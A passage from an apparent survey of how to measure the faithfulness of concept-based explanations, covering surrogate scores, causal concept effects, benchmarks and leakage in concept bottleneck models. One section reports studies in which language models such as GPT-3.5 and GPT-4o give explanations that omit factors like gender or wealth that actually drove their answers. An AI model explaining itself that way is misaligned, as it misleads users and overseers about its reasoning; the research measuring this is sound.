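Kumar and Ahuja, who published their work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, therefore rejected deletion and designed a surrogate measure. They wanted the surrogate to be simple, because it stands for the arithmetic a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and its output should match the network's for all classes, not only the predicted one. For class i, their surrogate is

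ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ,

where cᵢₖ is the score of the class's k-th concept and αᵢₖ is its importance.

They measure the error in two ways. The raw-score error is the average absolute difference between ŷᵢ and the network's raw score yᵢ, over all images and classes. For the probability error, they turn both sets of scores into probabilities and compute

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the network gives "wolf" 70% and "husky" 30%, and the surrogate gives each 50%, the error is 0.2. They report both because raw scores have no fixed scale, which makes their errors hard to interpret, while probabilities mostly reflect the top class.

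Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on three artificial ones. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, further trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The perfect explanation copies the network's last layer, with each class's weight vector as a concept direction and the vector's length as the concept's importance. The partly random explanation has the same directions but random importances, and the fully random one has random directions as well.

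They scored all three with their own surrogate and with two from earlier work. One, from the ICE method, rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and feeds them to the network's own head. The other, used in Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, rebuilds them with a small trained network. Each cell gives the share of images on which the surrogate's top class matched the network's, followed by the probability error.

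| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | Yeh and colleagues' surrogate | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Fully random | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

Random importances get a perfect score with ICE's surrogate because it never uses them. More strangely, the trained surrogate matches the network on 97.6% of images when given the fully random explanation, but on only 9.0% when given the perfect one. The perfect explanation already contains the network's outputs, apart from a constant for each class, so the 9.0% must reflect a failure to train the surrogate. The surrogate has about a million adjustable parameters and may have reached 97.6% by learning where each class tends to fall along a random direction. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it with a different loss,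 it scored about 6% on all three explanations.

Only the linear surrogate passes the check, but it was bound to get the top row right because it has the same form as the layer it approximates. The probability error is 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when everything is random, so near the top of its range it barely distinguishes an explanation with the right directions from a meaningless one, whereas the match on the top class distinguishes them easily.

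The explanation with a perfect score would be useless to a person, because it lists one concept per class, and that concept is whatever raises the class's output. It would explain the label "wolf" by "wolf". Kumar and Ahuja therefore want researchers to report the score alongside a measure of how well people understand the explanation.

### How CRAFT can match the label and still fail

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods that discover their own concepts, with five concepts per class. CRAFT is the matrix factorisation method of Fel and colleagues, and ICE is an earlier one of the same kind. CDISCO uses a different factorisation, and C-SHAP is the discovery method of Yeh and colleagues. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a variant that finds its concepts in image segments. The SAE had 505 features, of which five could be active at a time. These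 are the results on ResNet-50:

| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Rank correlation of class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. CRAFT's surrogate picks the network's label 90.6% of the time but has nearly the same probability error as a random explanation. Both can happen when the surrogate ranks the classes correctly but gets the size of their scores wrong. For example, suppose the network gives "chair" a raw score of 6.7 and the other 100 classes a score of 0. The probability of "chair" is then e^6.7 / (e^6.7 + 100), or 0.89. If the surrogate's scores are all ten times too small, "chair" still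 has the highest score, 0.67, but its probability is only 0.019, so the probability error is 0.87.

If every importance in an explanation is a tenth of its correct value, the relative importances are right and multiplying them all by ten would remove the error. Part of CRAFT's error may therefore come from its units. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for and isn't designed to produce values that add up to a raw score. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the weights of the network's last layer, which have the right units. It would be fairer to fit one scale factor per method before measuring the error.

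Rescaling would not fix everything, because the rank correlation ignores scale and CRAFT's is only 0.068. Its surrogate puts the classes below the top one in almost random order. Kumar and Ahuja attribute this to the fact that most of these methods find each class's concepts using only that class's images. To score "lobster" for a photograph of a chair, the surrogate has to use lobster concepts that were never fitted to chairs. The order of the lower classes would matter to a developer investigating near misses, but may not matter to someone who wants to know why the label is "chair".

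The best method also depends on the network and the measure. On VGG11, an older image network, the SAE had by far the smallest raw-score error. But its probability error was 0.567, and it matched the top class 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE. In a third experiment, a network estimated people's ages from photographs with an average error of 5.14 years. The SAE's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

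The paper that introduced HU-MCD used a deletion test to argue that the method was more faithful than MCD. When the linear surrogate was used instead, HU-MCD was more faithful only when both methods had few concepts, and MCD did better as the number grew.

The surrogate's error could also help a method decide when to abstain, since computing it for an image requires no label. Suppose a method withholds its explanation whenever the probability error exceeds 0.1. The benchmark gives only average errors, but we can use them to calculate the largest share of images each method could explain. Since the error can't exceed 1, CRAFT, with an average of 0.878, could explain at most 14% of the images. The SAE could explain at most 89%, and its actual share could be much lower.

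This applies only to the network's final layer, where the step from activations to class scores is linear. An explanation could reproduce that step exactly without showing how the network computed the activations. For an earlier layer, a weighted sum of concepts would not reproduce what the layers after it do, and Kumar and Ahuja leave this case to future work.

### Letting the network do the arithmetic

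For earlier layers, researchers usually replace the activations with ones rebuilt from the concepts and run the rest of the network unchanged. This is the standard way to evaluate SAEs on language models. The rest of the network serves as the surrogate, although its computation is too complex for a reader to do mentally.

The usual score is the recovered loss, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports. The baseline for this score is a model with all the activations set to zero, which makes high scores easy to get. If the model's loss is 3 with its own activations, 10 with zeros and 3.35 with the rebuilt activations, the recovered loss is 95%. But the increase from 3 to 3.35 means the model typically gives the correct next word about 30% less probability.

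Other papers report how often the top prediction stays the same. In *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), SAEs for a model trained on medical histories preserved 98.6% of the top predictions at one layer and 98.1% at the other. These figures also cover positions such as dates of birth, so they don't show how well the SAEs preserve the predicted diagnoses. CRAFT's result is another reason not to rely on such figures alone.

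Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, try to turn the comparison into a guarantee. They show that

model's loss ≤ loss with the rebuilt activations + average gap between the two losses + penalty for missing features.

The penalty covers new texts that need SAE features which did not appear in an earlier sample. After adding a margin for sampling error, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B that were lower than the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. Uniform guessing is easy to beat, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens to choose from. The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so two models could have the same loss and disagree about every other token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their certificate covers the model's predictive behaviour and not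 the meaning of any feature.

In Llama, later layers were easier to certify, partly because the rest of the network amplified errors less. Errors also build up when researchers replace many layers at once. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) cites an attempt to replace whole blocks of a language model with readable components. The replacement matched the original model's output only about half the time, even for fairly simple behaviour.

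### Training the concepts to preserve the prediction

A method can also make faithfulness a goal when it looks for concepts. CRAFT and ICE choose their concepts to rebuild the activations A as accurately as possible, and only afterwards work out how the concepts affect the output. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add the network's predictions to the objective. They minimise

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q),

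where UWᵀ contains the rebuilt activations, and p and q are the class probabilities that the head computes from the original and the rebuilt ones. The KL divergence measures how far q is from p and is zero if they are equal. The weight λ needs tuning: a small value improved the results, but with very large ones they got worse on two of the three datasets.

One test used only images that the network had labelled correctly. For the class "train", CRAFT's rebuilt activations kept the right label on 40% of the images, while FACE's kept it on all of them. For English springer spaniels, CRAFT and ICE also kept the label, but the probabilities shifted a lot. The methods' explanations can also differ. For a set of rabbit photographs, CRAFT's top concept was the head, and FACE's was the fur on the body.

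Bhusal and colleagues scored the methods by deletion and insertion. They set concepts to zero in the last layer before the head and measured the area above the accuracy curve for deletion and below it for insertion, so higher is better in both cases. On ten classes of everyday photographs with the network ResNet-34, they got these results:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
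| ICE | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.220 |

FACE does best on all three, but its KL divergence is only slightly lower than CRAFT's, even though FACE is trained to minimize it. The gap was larger on another network, MobileNetV2, where FACE's KL divergence was 0.221 and CRAFT's was 0.400.

We can partly convert these results to Kumar and Ahuja's measure, probability error, which is at most √(KL/2) by a standard inequality. If the reported divergences are averages over images and use natural logarithms, the average probability error is at most 0.33 for FACE and 0.35 for CRAFT. These limits also assume that the network's own head computes the output from the rebuilt activations, as in ICE's surrogate.

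Nobody seems to have scored FACE with the linear surrogate, and it might do badly. FACE gets its importances from the same kind of sensitivity analysis as CRAFT, so the importances may have the same problem with units, and FACE's training objective doesn't involve them. CRAFT scores fairly well in the deletion test, at 0.752, but close to random in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark. The two studies used different networks, images and numbers of concepts, so the choice of measure may not be the only cause of this difference. The SAE that came first in the benchmark has no deletion score to compare with FACE's.

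A trivial concept could also do well in the deletion and insertion tests. FACE looks for concepts within the images of one class, and the average activation of those images will probably produce the class's label by itself. Inserting a direction close to this average would immediately restore the accuracy, and deleting it would destroy the accuracy, but the label "rabbit" would again be explained only by the concept "rabbit". The patches that Bhusal and colleagues print for FACE mostly show recognisable parts, so this may not have happened. Scoring the class average as a one-concept explanation would show how much of the result it could account for. Bhusal and colleagues also did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts as well as CRAFT's.

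### Why the measures disagree

The concepts an explanation lists can depend on how much of the model's output it has to match. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained a scene-recognition network in two ways, fitting one explanation to the network's scores for all classes and the other only to its predicted class. With human-labelled concepts, the top three for "bedroom" in the first explanation were bed, building and pillow, with building counting against the label. In the second they were cap, buffet and saucepan. The researchers also varied how the explanation encodes its concepts, for instance as yes-or-no labels or as probabilities, which gave six versions. Two versions typically shared only one or two of their top ten concepts. Some of this disagreement may come from instability in the fitting, and fitting the same version twice would show how much.

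Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are to be expected. They study explanations that score or select parts of the input, such as words or pixels, but their argument carries over to concepts. In their worked example, a model has four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. Three explanations assign different importances to the features, and three criteria each prefer a different one:

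| Importances of features 1 to 4 | Error in predicting the single drops (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation correctly predicts what happens when any single feature is removed. But feature 1 does little without the others, so keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1. All three criteria are measured correctly, but they test different claims: that the importances predict the effect of each feature, that the top features are enough for the prediction, and that the prediction needs them. A list of features with numbers does not specify which of these claims is meant.

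Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single criterion is correct and that the choice has to suit the explanation's purpose. They discuss the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A common method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. This is a reason not to split the effect if the notice is supposed to help people improve their applications or find errors in their records.

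A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the claim it tests, the comparisons behind it, how each comparison is judged and how the results are combined, and explains why these choices suit the purpose. For concepts, the details of the comparisons include the layer, the images, and either the surrogate or the method of removing a concept. Kumar and Ahuja's results suggest also reporting the scores that the same measure gives to a perfect explanation and a random one. CRAFT's probability error of 0.878 is hard to interpret by itself, but easy to interpret once we know that random concepts get 0.883.

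## Does changing a concept change the prediction as the explanation says?

If an explanation gives a concept the right weight, changing only that concept should change the output by that weight. In the collection where thick fur usually appears with snow, the regression gave fur a weight of 2.9, but changing only the fur changes the "wolf" score by 0.5, so the explanation fails this test.

Goyal and colleagues named the quantity behind this test in 2019. The causal concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

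E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where E is the average over inputs. The term do(C = c) means that somebody sets the concept to c, instead of picking out the inputs where it already has that value. The regression's 2.9 came from picking out photographs, and the 0.5 comes from setting the fur. For a single input, the individual effect is the output on the changed input minus the output on the original.

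### Why a clean change is hard to make

Suppose we thicken the fur with an image generator trained on the same photographs, where snow surrounds 90% of thick-furred animals and 10% of thin-furred ones. If the generator gives each animal its usual surroundings, thickening the fur also raises the share of snowy pictures by 80 percentage points. The measured effect is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9, and the edit seems to confirm the wrong explanation. Editing the activations can fail in the same way if the "thick fur" direction points partly towards snow. Even an edit that changes only the intended concept can, like deletion, produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data.

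When concepts affect one another in the world, it's also unclear what to hold fixed. Suppose the vocabulary includes "winter", which causes both snow and thick fur. If we change the season but keep the snow and fur fixed, the score doesn't change. If we let them change with the season, the score rises by 3.5. Both results are correct: the first is the direct effect of winter, and the second is its total effect.

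For this reason, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, add a causal model of the concepts to the explanation. A second component turns the concepts into an input for the network. They measure a concept's importance by its probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that setting the concept would have produced the label, given an input that has neither the concept nor the label. For the wolf classifier, this probability is 1 for snow, because adding snow always lifts the score past 1.5, and 0 for thick fur, because adding it never does. If the causal model is only partly known, the framework can return a range of probabilities instead of one number, which is a mild form of abstention.

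### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

To test explanation methods against known effects, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowdworkers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. The workers changed whether a review praised, criticised or didn't mention the food, service, ambiance or noise, and left everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text, and 99% of the edits had the intended result.

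An explanation should predict how much a model's output differs between two versions of a review. When the food changed from bad to good, a BERT model trained on the reviews raised its rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. For service, the model's rating rose by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98. A faithful explanation of the model should therefore report 1.42 for service, even though the model overestimates its effect.

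A simple baseline gave the best estimates overall. It finds a different review that already has the desired food, service, ambiance and noise, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. Almost none of the dedicated methods matched it, and it beat versions of TCAV and of Yeh and colleagues' concept scores. The comparison disadvantaged TCAV, which received no information about the concept's new value and so gave the same estimate whether a review's good food became bad or went unmentioned.

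### Texts generated from a known causal model

Human edits only approximate the text the reviewer would have written after a different meal. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing the causal model themselves. In their model of job applications, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. Equations with random noise set the value of each concept, and GPT-4o turns the values into a personal statement, using an invented persona and a template based on a real statement.

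To change a concept, they set its new value and recompute every concept that depends on it, keeping the noise, persona and template the same. GPT-4o then writes the text again without randomness, so the two texts differ only because of the change. The effect is exact for this artificial world and includes anything GPT-4o does differently in response to the concept, such as using a warmer tone for one gender.

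LIBERTy measures total effects, whereas CEBaB's editors held the other concepts fixed. An explanation that correctly gave the direct effect of gender would score lower on LIBERTy if changing gender also changed the education in the text.

The benchmark also includes interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence, and forum posts in which people describe symptoms. Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of three small models trained on these tasks, and of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. They report the distance between the estimated and true effects, which is 0 for a perfect explanation. They also report order-faithfulness, which is how often the explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect on the output. Guessing the order would score about 0.5.

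| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pre-trained network | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
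| Erasing the concept from the activations (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods look for an existing text that has the new value and otherwise resembles the original, but they measure resemblance differently. The method with the lowest error uses a network trained to predict the same label as the explained models, and part of its lead may come from this similarity. Its error was 0.16 when the explained model was of the same kind as this network, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, not much better than the next method's 0.52.

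Rewriting by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because language models are good at imitating human edits, which supplied CEBaB's correct answers. Another possible reason for its poor result on LIBERTy is that a language model prompted to change an applicant's gender has no information about how strongly gender affects education in this invented world, whereas matching uses texts from that world. The score therefore partly measures information about the data rather than about the network.

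Matching also tends to show an effect when a concept has none. The matched text always differs from the original in other ways, so the outputs will usually differ even if the model ignores the concept. One could estimate this noise by matching each text to another with the same value of the concept, and report only effects that are clearly larger. The average errors don't show how often a method finds an effect that doesn't exist, and they also hide other mistakes that matter to users. For example, the three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's assessment of applicants were work experience, education and race, but the best matching method listed age instead of race. GPT-4o was almost as sensitive to age as to race.

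### The smallest set of concepts that decides a label

Changing one concept at a time can miss concepts that matter when either one is enough for the prediction. Suppose a classifier computes 2 × snow + 2 × pine trees, with each concept counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and predicts "wolf" when the score is above 1.5. A photograph with both scores 4. Erasing either one leaves a score of 2, so neither seems to matter, but erasing both lowers the score to 0 and changes the prediction.

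Canizales and colleagues therefore search for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the label when every other listed concept is erased, and that would no longer do so if any concept were dropped from it. In this example, {snow} and {pine trees} are both abductive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label, when erasing only part of the set would not. The only contrastive explanation in this example is {snow, pine trees}.

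They take the direction for each concept from CLIP's text encoder. For other networks, they map the activations into CLIP's space, erase the concepts there and map the result back. They compare three ways of erasing:

- Ortho, their own method, makes the activations orthogonal to the erased directions. It keeps their projections on the other concepts and otherwise changes as little as possible.
- SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept directions and leaves out the erased ones. Anything the sum cannot express is lost, even if no concept is erased.
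- LEACE learns from labelled examples how to change the activations, as little as possible, so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

The experiments covered CLIP, two ResNet-18 networks and two VGG19 networks, with either satellite images or photographs of animals and objects. For each network, the researchers explained one group of correct predictions and one group of mistakes. Some results are sensible. For example, "harbour" is sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" for some pictures of deer. Short explanations applied to more images than long ones, and in most groups ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image.

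Others are strange. The most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's correct predictions of "annual crop" included {fairy} and {coal}, and those for lakes that it mistook for forest included {smoke, rat, duck}. Canizales and colleagues treat such concepts as signs that the network relies on irrelevant features, but the "fairy" direction might overlap with something relevant that has no name in the vocabulary. Adding random directions as decoys and counting how often they appear in explanations would help distinguish these possibilities. The number of explanations is another reason for caution. For one group of VGG19's mistakes, a search found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image. Each may pass the test, but a list of the five most common ones does little to explain what decided a particular image.

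The search also takes a shortcut. A sufficient set must preserve the label whichever of the other concepts are erased, but checking every combination is impossible for a large vocabulary, so the algorithms check only the case where all the others are erased. This is enough if restoring a concept never changes the label, but a concept that counts against the label can change it. Suppose the wolf classifier also subtracted 1.8 for a collar. A thick-furred wolf in snow with a collar would score 1.7. Snow alone gives 3, so {snow} passes the check, but snow with the collar gives 1.2 and the label changes. When the researchers restored up to ten random concepts to common abductive explanations, the label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the group. For contrastive explanations, they proved that the shortcut gives the same minimal sets without assuming that restoring a concept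 never changes the label.

The definitions already allow for a vocabulary that explains nothing. If erasing every listed concept from an image leaves the predicted label unchanged, the empty set is sufficient and no contrastive explanation exists. Reporting this would be an informative way to abstain, but the experiments exclude such images.

A dash in the published results means instead that the search found nothing within its limits, such as a maximum of ten hours. With LEACE, for example, the search found no abductive explanations for either group of ResNet-18 predictions in the main results. Yet every included image passed the test with the full vocabulary, so some minimal set must exist. A tool for users would have to distinguish cases where no set of these concepts explains the label from cases where the search ran out of time.

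### Do language models name the concepts that mattered?

The same test applies to the concepts a language model mentions when it explains its own answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character. When they swapped the genders and left the rest of the description unchanged, it chose the candidate now described as a woman 70% of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

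Their method automates this comparison. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes versions that replace or remove one of them. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the average KL divergence between the answers to the changed and original questions, and its stated importance is the share of explanations that cite it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between effect and stated importance across the concepts in a question. The estimates pool information from similar questions, because each question has only a few concepts.

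On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, their scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals overlap widely. On the bias questions, the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

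One question that Matton and colleagues tested describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and every explanation cited the tasks the men were doing. But the tasks had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, while the men's wealth, which the explanations never mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help. They conclude that its explanations hide the influence of safety training, which discourages answers about social groups.

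Claude's result on this question shows a weakness of the score. All three concepts had an effect of 0.03, so the accurate explanation was that none of them mattered much. A correlation can't measure the accuracy of that explanation, because it is undefined if the model never mentions any concept and mostly reflects noise if all the effects are close to zero. Claude still got 0.45, probably in large part because the method pools questions. Reporting effect sizes alongside the correlation would make such cases visible.

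Editing the question tests an explanation without looking inside the model. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) look inside the model for the concepts its explanation mentions. In one task, the model completes statements that take two steps, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. If it answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, they check whether "Ingmar Bergman" can be decoded from its activations at the points where earlier work found such intermediate answers. If not, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

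The other tasks are classifying news articles and legal texts. For these, they gradually subtract the direction of a mentioned concept from the activations and fit a line to the probability of the chosen label. The concept counts as important if the slope is positive and statistically significant. As written, this means a concept is important if removing it makes the label more likely, so the published formula presumably has the sign reversed. The table gives the rates of unfaithfulness when the model's answer was correct.

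| Model | Two-step questions: explanations whose intermediate answer was not found | News: mentioned concepts that failed the test | Legal texts: mentioned concepts that failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.2% | 4.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.2% | 26.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.9% | 13.4% | 5.2% |

When the answer was wrong, the rates were usually but not always higher. The highest was 68.4%, for Gemma 2 27B on legal texts.

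The figures for two-step questions depend on how well the decoder works. Even when the models answered correctly, the decoder found the true intermediate answer only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may have used a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. The decoder may also have missed some names. Finding a name in the activations also does not prove that the model used it.

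The classification test does intervene, but it counts any significant effect, however small. Gemma 2 9B's rate of 4% on news would be more informative if we knew how many unmentioned concepts would also pass. NeuroFaith also tests only the concepts that an explanation mentions, so the nursing explanations could get a perfect score despite leaving out gender, if age and skills had some effect. An explanation that mentions no concepts has no score, because the formula divides by the number of concepts mentioned.

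Bhan and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise unfaithful explanations from the model's activations, with F1 scores between 61% and 75%. This may be little better than calling every explanation unfaithful, which would give an F1 score of 67% by the usual definition if half of them were. In the two-step task, pushing the activations in the "faithful" direction repaired about 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations.

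### Does the concept score respond to the image?

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) changes the input but measures the effect on concept scores rather than on the prediction. It audits scores for three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The scores come from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, or from a vision-language model that answers questions about the image. The audit divides each image into about seven regions, blacks out different combinations of them and records how each concept's score changes. It measures faithfulness as the correlation between how much of the concept's evidence is hidden and how far the score moves.

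The test used 40 images, ten from each of four public collections. These are the lowest and highest average correlations among the collections, under one of the two weighting schemes:

| Concept | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither source of scores is better for every concept, so a single figure for each would be misleading. The vision-language model may do well on blood vessels because its score falls whenever the image gets darker. Vessels run through much of the retina, so hiding more of them usually means blacking out more of the image. Comparing masks that cover the same area but different amounts of vessel would show whether the score responds to the vessels or to the darkening.

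A low correlation would be a reason to withhold that concept, because its score may not reflect what is in the picture. But even a high correlation would not show that a diagnosis depends on the concept, just as an accurate score for "pointed ears" would not show that the wolf classifier uses ears. The experiment doesn't include a diagnosis, and Mollapour and colleagues state that their results are not causal proof. Testing whether a prediction depends on a concept requires changing the concept and seeing whether the label changes, which is easiest in a CBM.

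## Are models that predict through concepts faithful by construction?

A CBM seems to avoid most of the problems of post-hoc explanations. It computes the label only from the concept scores, so an explanation that lists the scores includes every input to the head. If the head is linear, the surrogate error is zero, and changing a score changes the output by exactly that change times the score's weight.

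The argument is sound, but it covers only the step from the scores to the label. For "wolf, because of thick fur" to be faithful, the score named "thick fur" must also measure fur. Suppose that, for thick-furred animals, this score is 0.9 in snow and 0.7 on grass. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, both count as thick fur, so the concept accuracy is perfect. But if the head predicts "wolf" only when the score is above 0.8, it separates these animals by whether they are in snow, while the explanation mentions only fur. This is an example of leakage, where a score carries information beyond what its concept means.

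### Three ways to train a bottleneck

How easily a CBM leaks depends on how its designer trains it. Koh and colleagues proposed three procedures, which Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe as follows:

- Independent training: the encoder learns to predict the concepts from images, and the head learns to predict the label from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training.
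- Sequential training: the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's scores.
- Joint training: both learn at once, by minimising a weighted sum of the label loss and the concept loss.

Joint training rewards the encoder for letting the fur score vary with snow if that helps predict the label. The weight on the concept loss limits this. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment on artificial data in which leakage fell as this weight rose. Sequential training doesn't reward the encoder in this way, but the head can still use any extra information in the scores. A head trained independently is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn that 0.9 and 0.7 mean different things.

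The designer also chooses between soft scores, which are probabilities, and hard scores, which the model rounds to 0 or 1 before passing them to the head. If every hard score is correct, the scores equal the concept labels and carry no other information. A hard score can leak information only by being wrong, for example if the collar score is 1 whenever there is snow, and an auditor can see such errors in the concept accuracy.

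Independent training with hard scores would therefore be the obvious choice if accuracy didn't matter. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that independently trained models can do worse than ordinary networks and that the most accurate CBMs use soft scores. Rounding alone can lower accuracy only slightly. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models with soft and hard scores on the bird photographs, using all 112 attributes, and got accuracies of 67.5% and 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%.

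### Odd or even, without a usable concept

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration of leakage. They sequentially trained a CBM to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a three" and "is a four". They removed every three and four from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. A model that used only the concepts' meaning would be right about half the time. The CBM was right about 69% of the time, even though its explanation for every digit would be "not a three, not a four".

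Lockhart and colleagues explain how this can happen with points on a plane. Their points form four groups, arranged so that knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help to predict the label. A simple encoder learns a direction w that separates "present" from "absent" and outputs σ(w·x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w points straight up and has length 1, the centres of the groups get these scores:

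| Centre of group | Concept | Label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | absent | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | absent | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | present | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | present | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The soft score records how far a point lies from the boundary, and in this arrangement that distance reveals the label, even though nobody trained the encoder to reveal it. The same happens with the digits. The scores for "is a three" may all be tiny, but they still vary with the shape of the digit.

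To test how much information the scores contain, Lockhart and colleagues replaced the head with a rule that predicts from the three training examples with the closest scores. On the points, it was right 85.6% of the time with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones. On the digits without threes and fours, it was right 67.3% of the time with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. When they put the threes and fours back, hard scores gave 59.6%, almost exactly the 60% that the two concepts allow. About a fifth of the digits are threes or fours, which the model can get right, and it can guess the rest correctly half the time. Soft scores gave 64.2%, so leakage also adds to accuracy when the concepts are useful.

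Rounding discards genuine doubt along with the leaked information. Lockhart and colleagues built another set of points in which one label is for cases whose concept can't be determined. Hard scores gave 51.9% there and soft ones 99.7%. As a compromise, they ran the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result and then averaged them. This gave 95.2% on the doubtful cases and 50.2% on the digits. Averaging without rounding first brought the leakage back, with 64.9% on the digits.

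### Measuring leakage in bits

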